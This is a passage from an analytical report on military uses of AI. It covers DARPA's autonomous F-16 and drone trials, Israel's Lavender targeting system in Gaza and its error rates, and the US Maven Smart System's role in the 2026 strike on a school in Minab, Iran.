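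Engineers can still write cruder limits that protect civilians, such as a ban on firing outside a set area, after a set time or near the coordinates of a hospital. Choosing a backup action is harder for a weapon than for an aircraft in a dive, which should nearly always pull up. Holding fire is the obvious backup for a weapon that attacks vehicles on a road, but not for one that defends a ship against missiles.

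### How the programme measured trust

DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would trust an agent enough to leave the dogfighting to it. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors measured their physiological responses for signs of whether they trusted the AI. In January 2023 the test pilot school ran another trust experiment in simulators and planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A. DARPA described these methods without giving results.

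Physiological signs alone can't show whether a pilot's trust is calibrated, because a calm pilot may be trusting a bad agent. Researchers would have to compare the pilot's reactions with how well the agent was flying, and include some fights in which the agent was about to make a mistake.

There is more evidence about the F-16's ground-collision system. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots liked it partly because its single manoeuvre matched their own training. Test pilots trusted it more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable, and being able to turn it off also increased trust. But one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and so lose its protection. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. These findings may not apply to a dogfighting agent, whose manoeuvres are much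 more varied and harder for a pilot to anticipate.

### Combat aircraft without pilots

The air force has since moved from one experimental jet to modified standard F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent had flown one of them (DARPA, 2026). A pilot on board could return the jet to human control with a switch. The next phase concerns combat beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI would perform in such combat and how far people could trust it.

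The air force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones meant to fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. One of them, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), its maker, General Atomics, blamed the crash on an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company announced in the same statement, on 21 May, that flights had resumed with corrected software.

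The autopilot handles basic flying and is separate from the "AI pilot" that carries out a mission, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design. The crash therefore shows how an error in the supporting software can destroy an aircraft, but it is not evidence that the AI pilot made a mistake. Run-time assurance has the same weakness. If an aircraft is heavier than the weight used in its monitor's calculations, it might not be able to pull up as sharply as the monitor predicts, so the backup could start too late.

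Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response to the crash validated the air force's choice to accept risk in testing instead of in operations, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. Losing a drone over a desert is better than discovering the fault in war. Learning from such failures is part of high-reliability practice, but finding one fault can't show how many others remain.

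Testing has continued quickly. In September 2026 the air force was preparing to use its drones in a large exercise for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). In a demonstration the next month, an F-22 controlled another type of drone, the YFQ-44A, in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). A third type, the YFQ-48A, made its first fully autonomous flight soon after officials announced a goal of 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

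Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that by 1 December the YFQ-42A had also fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital and the airspace secluded, so the test could check the launch but not whether the drone would distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner in crowded airspace.

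## Lavender: a list of human targets with a known error rate

No sensor can measure whether a person is a civilian, but Israeli intelligence officers say their army used a machine learning system called Lavender to estimate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers say that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the army bombed people in their homes largely because of Lavender's scores, although it knew that about one name in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denies this and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts find information.

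### The officers' account

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. They said the Lavender system used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100. Developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and people who resembled them got higher ratings. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and lists features that could raise a rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

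In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had cross-checked the evidence on each one. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October, the army extended the practice of bombing homes to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender, until then only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had picked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people.

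From then on, officers did not have to check why the software had marked a junior suspect or examine the raw intelligence. A senior officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking that the suspect's voice was male, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and three said it used unguided bombs on these targets to save more expensive bombs.

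### The military's account

On the day the investigation appeared, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to The Washington Times (2024). The IDF told Abraham that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. Four days after the statement, a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024).

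In a fuller account published that June and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says staff regularly update the database and verify its data. According to the IDF, Lavender is not a list of confirmed fighters whom the army may attack, and analysts may not treat a person's presence in it as sufficient proof. The IDF also says the database produces no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain, but that such tools reduce errors by directing analysts to the most relevant and recent sources. It says it needs them because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians.

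The IDF also says that before a strike, a trained analyst must establish that a person meets the legal definition of a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after considering legal and humanitarian advice as well as military needs. Each strike requires its own assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm, so a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for a whole class of targets would break the rules. The IDF calls it "completely false" that these tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them for unlawful strikes.

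### What outsiders have been able to check

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) tries to reconcile the IDF's account with the officers'. The two partly describe different things, since the IDF explains what its rules require and the officers describe what happened in the first weeks. Both could be true if staff ignored the rules, but the officers say the army itself approved the shortcut, which contradicts the IDF's account.

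The accounts also differ on what Lavender is. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at the military's Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Abraham quotes the same officer as saying that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement of April 2024, though it can't show how officers used the scores after October 2023.

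The six officers are anonymous, which makes their account harder to test, but not all of them were hostile to the system. B. said that it had "proven itself", and another officer defended accepting its errors for junior targets. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

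Later reporting has added evidence about related data, but little about Lavender. In September 2025 +972 Magazine reported that a classified army database listed only one in four of some 6,000 detainees from Gaza as militants. This suggests that the army often held people it did not classify as fighters, but soldiers detain people for many reasons, and the figure doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy. The magazine also reported that month that Microsoft had cut off cloud services that Unit 8200 used to store millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, the commander of the Israeli military's Matzpen software unit describes extensive use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran.

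### What an error rate of 10 per cent covers

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake, though the army may have attacked only some of them. The error rate comes from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower. For example, if 30 of 300 sampled names were wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people.

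Sampling error is probably a smaller problem than the changes to the list. B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the list peaked at 37,000 names. Lowering the threshold adds the people against whom the evidence is weakest. Suppose the tested threshold gave 20,000 names, of which 90 per cent were right, and a lower one added 17,000 names, of which 60 per cent were right. The longer list would contain 8,800 wrong names (2,000 + 6,800), an error rate of 24 per cent.

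The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they may have accepted people who were not fighters. If one in ten of the names they accepted belonged to a non-fighter, the real error rate would be 19 per cent instead of 10.

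The sample may also have missed mistakes that arose later. B. said most errors occurred when a target gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home. A checker who correctly confirmed that the phone's original owner belonged to Hamas could still miss this kind of error.

### Why rare targets produce long lists of wrong names

A test can be right about most people and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Take an invented population of a million people, of whom 10,000 are fighters, and a test that is right 95 per cent of the time for fighters and non-fighters alike:

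fighters flagged: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500  
non-fighters flagged: 5% of 990,000 = 49,500  
total flagged: 59,000  
share of those flagged who are fighters: 9,500 / 59,000 ≈ 16%

Non-fighters outnumber fighters by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them can put more non-fighters than fighters on the list. For the list to be 90 per cent correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one non-fighter in 940.

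Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate already takes this into account, because the checkers sampled names that the software had picked. If it wrongly marked 3,700 of the roughly 2.26 million people in Gaza who were not militants, an official could truthfully say that it correctly cleared 99.8 per cent of non-militants, even though one in ten of its targets was a mistake.

Lavender's false alarms are hard to count because of the way developers probably trained it. Human Rights Watch thinks they used "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data contain suspected militants and a much larger group of people with no labels. Someone in the larger group may be a civilian or an undiscovered fighter, so developers can't tell from these data alone whether flagging that person is an error. To find out, somebody has to investigate the people flagged, as the army reportedly did once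 with its sample.

### The single name in front of an officer

An officer who knows nothing else about a name can reasonably put the chance that it is right at 90 per cent. But that figure does not show which names are mistakes, and the evidence behind the names can vary greatly. Suppose that strong evidence supports 800 names out of 1,000, and 98 per cent of these are right, while the other 200 rest only on patterns of phone use, and 58 per cent are right. The whole list is 90 per cent right (784 + 116 = 900), but a name from the smaller group is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The officer could find out which group a name belongs to by checking the underlying intelligence, but not by checking the person's sex.

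That check would miss any man listed by mistake, and the officers described mistakes involving people who resembled militants in the data, such as police officers, relatives, and men with the same name as a fighter. It could catch the error if a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not if he had passed it to his brother. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong and 90 of the 100 were men, removing the 10 women would lower the error rate only from 10 to 9.1 per cent (90 / 990). If the mistakes were instead spread evenly across the population, half of the wrong names would be women, and removing them would cut the rate to about 5 per cent.

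One officer told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically". Treating mistakes this way conflicts with the legal duty to verify each target. Human Rights Watch adds that the law presumes people to be civilians, whereas a suspicion score can lead officers to presume the opposite.

B. offered a better argument for the machine: a statistical system deserved more trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger could well have made human judgements worse, and nobody has published an error rate for the older manual process. But this justifies using the software as one source of evidence, not dropping the others.

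### The ICRC on decision-support systems

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines the ICRC's own observations with a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, who also wrote UNIDIR's study of predictability. Holland Michel separates what a system measures from what its designers assume the measurements mean. Software can count the calls between two phones exactly, but designers can only assume that frequent calls show membership of the same organisation and that nobody else uses either phone. An American system called SKYNET used movements and phone use to rate a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to al-Qaeda than many of its actual members.

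Such assumptions may do little harm in most cases but be disastrous in one. In June 2015 an air strike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software that predicted low civilian harm did not account for secondary explosions, an omission that would hardly matter in a strike on one person in open country. The strike went ahead even though people knew the target was a bomb factory, which a military official later noted should have made them doubt the estimate.

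Holland Michel also warns that one system may combine several steps that people used to take separately, so that the user only approves or rejects the result. Research on automation bias has also found that users expect errors less after a long run of correct outputs, even when they know the error rate. B. recalled that officers checked more at first and stopped once they found that Lavender was usually right. The report lists the lowered threshold in Gaza alongside cases where users adjusted a tool's settings until it gave the output they needed.

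The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge an output, compare it with another source and have enough time to deliberate. It considers relying on one system's output alone unlikely to satisfy an attacker's legal duty to assess the available information. The IDF's published rules are consistent with that view, so the IDF's dispute with the officers is mainly about what people did.

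### Permissive rules or a design that discouraged checking

If the officers' account is broadly right, one explanation is that the army misused an otherwise useful tool. Lavender was an auxiliary tool until commanders approved its use as the main basis for attacks on junior suspects. Officers said they were not required to examine the raw intelligence, which implies at least some was available. Commanders also chose the threshold, the bombs and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

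Alternatively, the design may have made real checking unlikely whatever the rules required. The Unit 8200 commander's book describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and thorough checks would restore it. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take one officer about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each name and finish in 37 days, but if each name needed a full day, they would take more than a year. An analyst who sees only a score also has no evidence to check, although a database that linked each name to its sources, as the IDF describes, would make checking much easier.

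The evidence favours misuse as the main explanation, because the army could have attacked fewer people or waited for analysts to catch up. The system's design made either choice harder by supplying far more names than anyone could investigate quickly. The rules on civilian deaths probably did more harm than errors in the list. An officer identified as A. described a typical calculation of one militant and ten civilians in a house. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 100 such strikes would kill 90 militants, ten men marked by mistake and 1,000 other people. A list with no errors would prevent ten strikes and 110 deaths, but the remaining 90 strikes would still kill 900 civilians.

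## Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System is a broader decision-support system than Lavender, which reportedly gave Israeli officers names faster than they could check them. Staff can use Maven to find a target, choose a weapon and order the strike on a single screen. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One of the places they hit was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and US records still listed it as a military target about ten years after a wall separated it from the base. Officials disagree about whether AI contributed to the mistake, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

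### From data feeds to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system based on public demonstrations, press reports and company documents.

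The software first collects data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and the number has since grown considerably. The software can show satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models search the pictures and video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label.

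Once a user selects a target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection between them by hand. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help staff search and summarise documents.

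In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but that depends on how commanders use the time they save. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, estimated that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour job, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to one hour, an analyst could study the target for almost nine hours more, or process seven targets in the same ten hours with 18 minutes of analysis for each. The pace of the strikes on Iran suggests that commanders mostly chose more targets.

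According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven's models recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, the models were right less than 30 per cent of the time. These figures are old, and they probably matter little for Minab, because the military had had the building on file for years and didn't need a model to find it.

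### The attack and the death toll

Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has collected accounts from survivors, relatives and rescuers. Most accounts that give a time put the first missile at about 11.15 or 11.20 am, though the provincial governor said 10.45. The war had just begun, and teachers were closing the school and phoning parents to fetch their children. At least two missiles hit the site, less than a minute apart according to one teacher. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the next missile hit that room.

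Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to about 180. Iranian state media announced at least 175 deaths, and members of the U.S. Senate (2026) still used that figure in a letter to the Pentagon in July. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. On 9 April, the prosecutor of Minab lowered an official count from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. It matched most of the prosecutor's names to independent sources, so a total close to 156 is probably right. The higher figures mostly date from the first weeks, when many bodies were still unidentified.

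The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Associated Press reported in July, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Airwars notes that by June the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

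### How the building stayed on the target list

Anyone can check the building's history in satellite images. The New York Times found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. It also found that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. The Washington Post's own analysis, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), found a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school was also easy to find online.

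The public has only anonymous officials' accounts of what happened inside the US military. Those who spoke to different news organisations agree on the central point, that the military used an old record. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and a named agency is responsible for keeping each entry current. The entry for the school building still described a military target. Officers at Central Command used the Defense Intelligence Agency's data to produce the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. The officers were supposed to check the data, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had.

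The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

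The Decoder also cites a report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. Pictures from 2019 should already have shown the wall and the play area, so if the report is right, the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody studied the pictures closely, or the reviewers saw what the database had led them to expect.

Senior officials apparently received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN sources quoted in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). The targets went onto the strike list anyway. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN as reporting that commanders ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the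 underlying intelligence. Nobody outside the military knows whether Central Command carried it out, but one former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September 2026, based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the findings, which treat reliance on AI as one cause among several. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists much the same causes.

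Another was a cut of about 90 per cent in the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's civilian-harm officials reviewed the Minab site. According to The Public's Radio, such teams help commanders confirm that targets are military, and help draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Daily Herald that everyone there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after the cuts.

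A larger team might have caught the mistake, but NPR (2026) warned that nobody could call the strike a direct result of the cuts. The no-strike list was out of date before the cuts. Timing would have mattered too. If ten people had received 1,000 targets the day before the war and worked without a break, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. To check the targets more carefully, they would have needed to receive them earlier or have a way to pick out the doubtful ones.

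Finally, Bloomberg's sources said that staff relied too much on Maven. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes, and some people at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record. Overlooking the problem because no warning appeared would be automation bias. It is also a basic form of misplaced trust, since the staff seem to have relied on a check the software was not designed to make.

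The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others. Satellite images show that the building had visibly become a school. Several news organisations, using different sources, have reported that the target record was out of date. The claim about over-reliance on Maven depends much more on Bloomberg's sources. Investigators could best settle it by publishing what staff saw on their screens.

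Relying on a faulty record does not legally excuse an attacker. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* reports that a UN inquiry said the strike may have been a war crime.

### How much time the reviewers had

The time anyone could spend on the Minab entry depends on how many targets the military had prepared before the war and how early. The exact number is not public. The Washington Post's sources said that the United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, and that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before it, many of them from Israeli intelligence. The Post could not establish whether the school was one of these late additions, but a former senior defence official said it would be surprising if the school had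 not already been on a list.

Some rough limits are still possible. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, reports that people would normally look over each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Suppose 100 analysts did this for two days, working 12 hours a day:

total time: 100 × 2 × 12 = 2,400 hours  
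for 1,000 targets: 2 hours 24 minutes each  
for 3,000 targets: 48 minutes each

With 20 analysts, the times fall to about 29 and 10 minutes. The figure of 3,000 is roughly how many targets the United States hit in the first days, and the military may have needed all of them ready at the start.

Even ten minutes should be enough to open a recent picture and notice a painted sports field, but it is not enough to find out why two intelligence records disagree or to ask another agency for a new assessment. If reviewers had current pictures and looked at them, haste in the last two days may therefore explain why nobody caught the error then, but it can't explain why the entry had stayed wrong for most of a decade. During those years, the main shortage was of people assigned to the work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had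 declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

The pace remained high after the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that, at that speed, older targets may not have received a fresh review. By July, Central Command had reportedly nearly run out of targets on its list.

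### People, software or both

In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI was responsible and thought it unlikely. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence and study satellite pictures to build target lists. The sources included former military officials who knew how the process usually works but not always what happened in this case. According to them, the base was a "deliberate" target chosen long in advance. Maven's AI is mainly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, so it would have had little to do with choosing this one. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since comparing old and new images or searching the internet could have revealed the school.

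Bloomberg's account six months later contradicts this less than it seems to. Albergotti mainly explains how the error got into the records, and Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody caught it before the strike. Someone could have made the mistake years earlier, and others could have failed to check for it because they thought software would. Some reports do conflict about how the building reached the final list. Klare writes that it was on an AI-generated list, whereas officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause. Both could be right if Maven took the building from the old database and included it in a new ranking.

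Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a persuasive answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, because nobody has reported a malfunction, but a weaker answer to the charge that staff relied on it too much. If staff believed that Maven checked the age and consistency of intelligence, somebody at Palantir or Central Command had failed to make clear that it did not.

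*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an analysis for Newsweek, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who fears that a design flaw can do outsized damage when one system does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. In the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003, the operators were reassured because several batteries agreed, although the batteries may all have shared one error. Maven could reassure its operators in a similar way. If the target list, the priority ranking and the coordinates all come from one database entry, their agreement is no further evidence that the entry is right.

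Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing military tasks can produce the same errors faster. Armed forces could ask for software that looks for signs of civilians, but they rarely do.

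An older case supports Lewis's point about unchallenged assumptions. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified it. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were spread thin. That strike involved no AI and far fewer targets than the first day of the Iran war, so this kind of mistake can happen without AI or a large number of targets, though more targets give it more opportunities to happen.

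### Whether a flawless algorithm would have prevented it

Whether a more reliable algorithm would have helped depends on its task. A perfect detector would find every missile launcher in a video, but the school entered the process as an address in a database. If the data listed the building as part of a naval base, a perfect ranking program would rank it as part of one. A perfect program for matching weapons to targets would select a missile that was sure to hit it. The Tomahawks appear to have hit the building they were sent to, and less reliable missiles might have done less harm by missing it.

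A program that looked for errors in the target list could have helped. The change was visible in pictures taken years earlier, and targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a program would not have to be flawless. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the program flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones:

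wrong targets flagged: 90% of 5 = 4.5  
right targets flagged: 5% of 995 ≈ 50  
total flagged: about 54

Only about one flag in 12 would be a real error. The same arithmetic makes it dangerous to search a whole population for militants, because a false alarm can kill someone. Here a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. If each flag took an hour to check, five analysts could get through all 54 in about 11 hours.

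The example also suggests how the check could fail. Analysts who find that 11 flags in 12 are groundless may start to dismiss flags without checking them, especially when a commander wants the list by evening. If CNN's sources are right, Central Command ignored warnings about old intelligence, and a better algorithm would only have added another warning. A stronger design would work like the monitor on the X-62A and take a flagged target off the list until somebody had examined current evidence and cleared it. Commanders would be unable to strike some genuine targets for a day or so. This would usually matter little for fixed buildings that had been on file for years, but it could matter at the start of a war if a building housed missiles about to be fired.

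Some errors, such as targeting a military office that now houses families, would still not show up in pictures or on maps. Nobody has published how many of the other targets hit that day were wrong. If the school was the only error among 1,000 targets, the list was 99.9 per cent accurate, which would sound excellent in a test report.

### What the military learned from the strike

Lewis wants checks after each strike to find out how many targets were wrong. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting, the military completed the first two stages of its normal damage assessment within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, bring together all the available intelligence. CNN's sources called the lack of an order unprecedented for such a notable strike. One said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a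 repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of earlier strikes contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost the job.

Another source gave a more ordinary reason, that the third stage could not run alongside an independent investigation. A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was because investigators needed to look further into failures going back years. Meanwhile, Central Command shared what the investigators had learned with only a few officers, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it. This was close to the opposite of high-reliability practice, even if some of the secrecy was meant to protect the inquiry.

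### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

One strike can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept in November, Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence in Somalia. Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. It was then mainly a set of computer-vision models, which developers had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The military keeps secret how many strikes the software aided, so Shabibi compared civilian harm before and after it arrived. Harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

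The comparison is a reasonable test of the claim that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived. If looser rules doubled the number of strikes while Maven cut deaths per strike by a quarter, total deaths would still rise by half (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). Counting deaths per strike would not fully solve the problem, because looser rules also permit strikes that commanders would earlier have rejected as too risky. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, but only the US military has the records for this.

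Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's part is clearer than in Minab. In October 2019, during a US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. According to Barakat, the only survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

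Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine who was inside or why the vehicle was moving, and the commander had little time to find out. Without Maven, the men would probably have driven past unseen. Commanders want such detections because a vehicle overlooked on another night might carry fighters who kill American soldiers.

### Changes since the strike

Central Command has said little publicly about what it has changed. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was bringing in more analysts to vet targets as conditions in Iran shifted. In July the senators asked for the full investigation and a concrete plan to prevent another such strike.

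The clearest known change since the strike is in Maven's software. Bloomberg reported that Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag errors that people have missed. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder presents as a move in the same direction. Staff now have better reason to expect Maven to flag old intelligence, but Palantir has published no figures on how often the new functions catch a bad record.

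Those figures would matter, because people may check less once they know that software is checking too. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 80 per cent of bad entries and miss 20 per cent. If the software catches 90 per cent and the reviewers still catch 80 per cent of the rest, only 2 per cent get through. If the reviewers relax and catch just 20 per cent of the rest, 8 per cent get through, which is still better than before. But if the software catches only 60 per cent and the reviewers relax in the same way, 32 per cent get through, which is worse than having no software. The calculation assumes that the software and the people make different mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated entry and pictures, they will tend to miss the same schools.

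More checking of target files can't prevent every kind of error either. In early September the Pentagon was investigating a strike that had hit a wedding in Iran. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that it had followed an exhaustive process with several layers of checks on target locations. The missile may have missed its target, in which case the target file could have been correct.

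## Language models in military planning, and the dispute over their reliability

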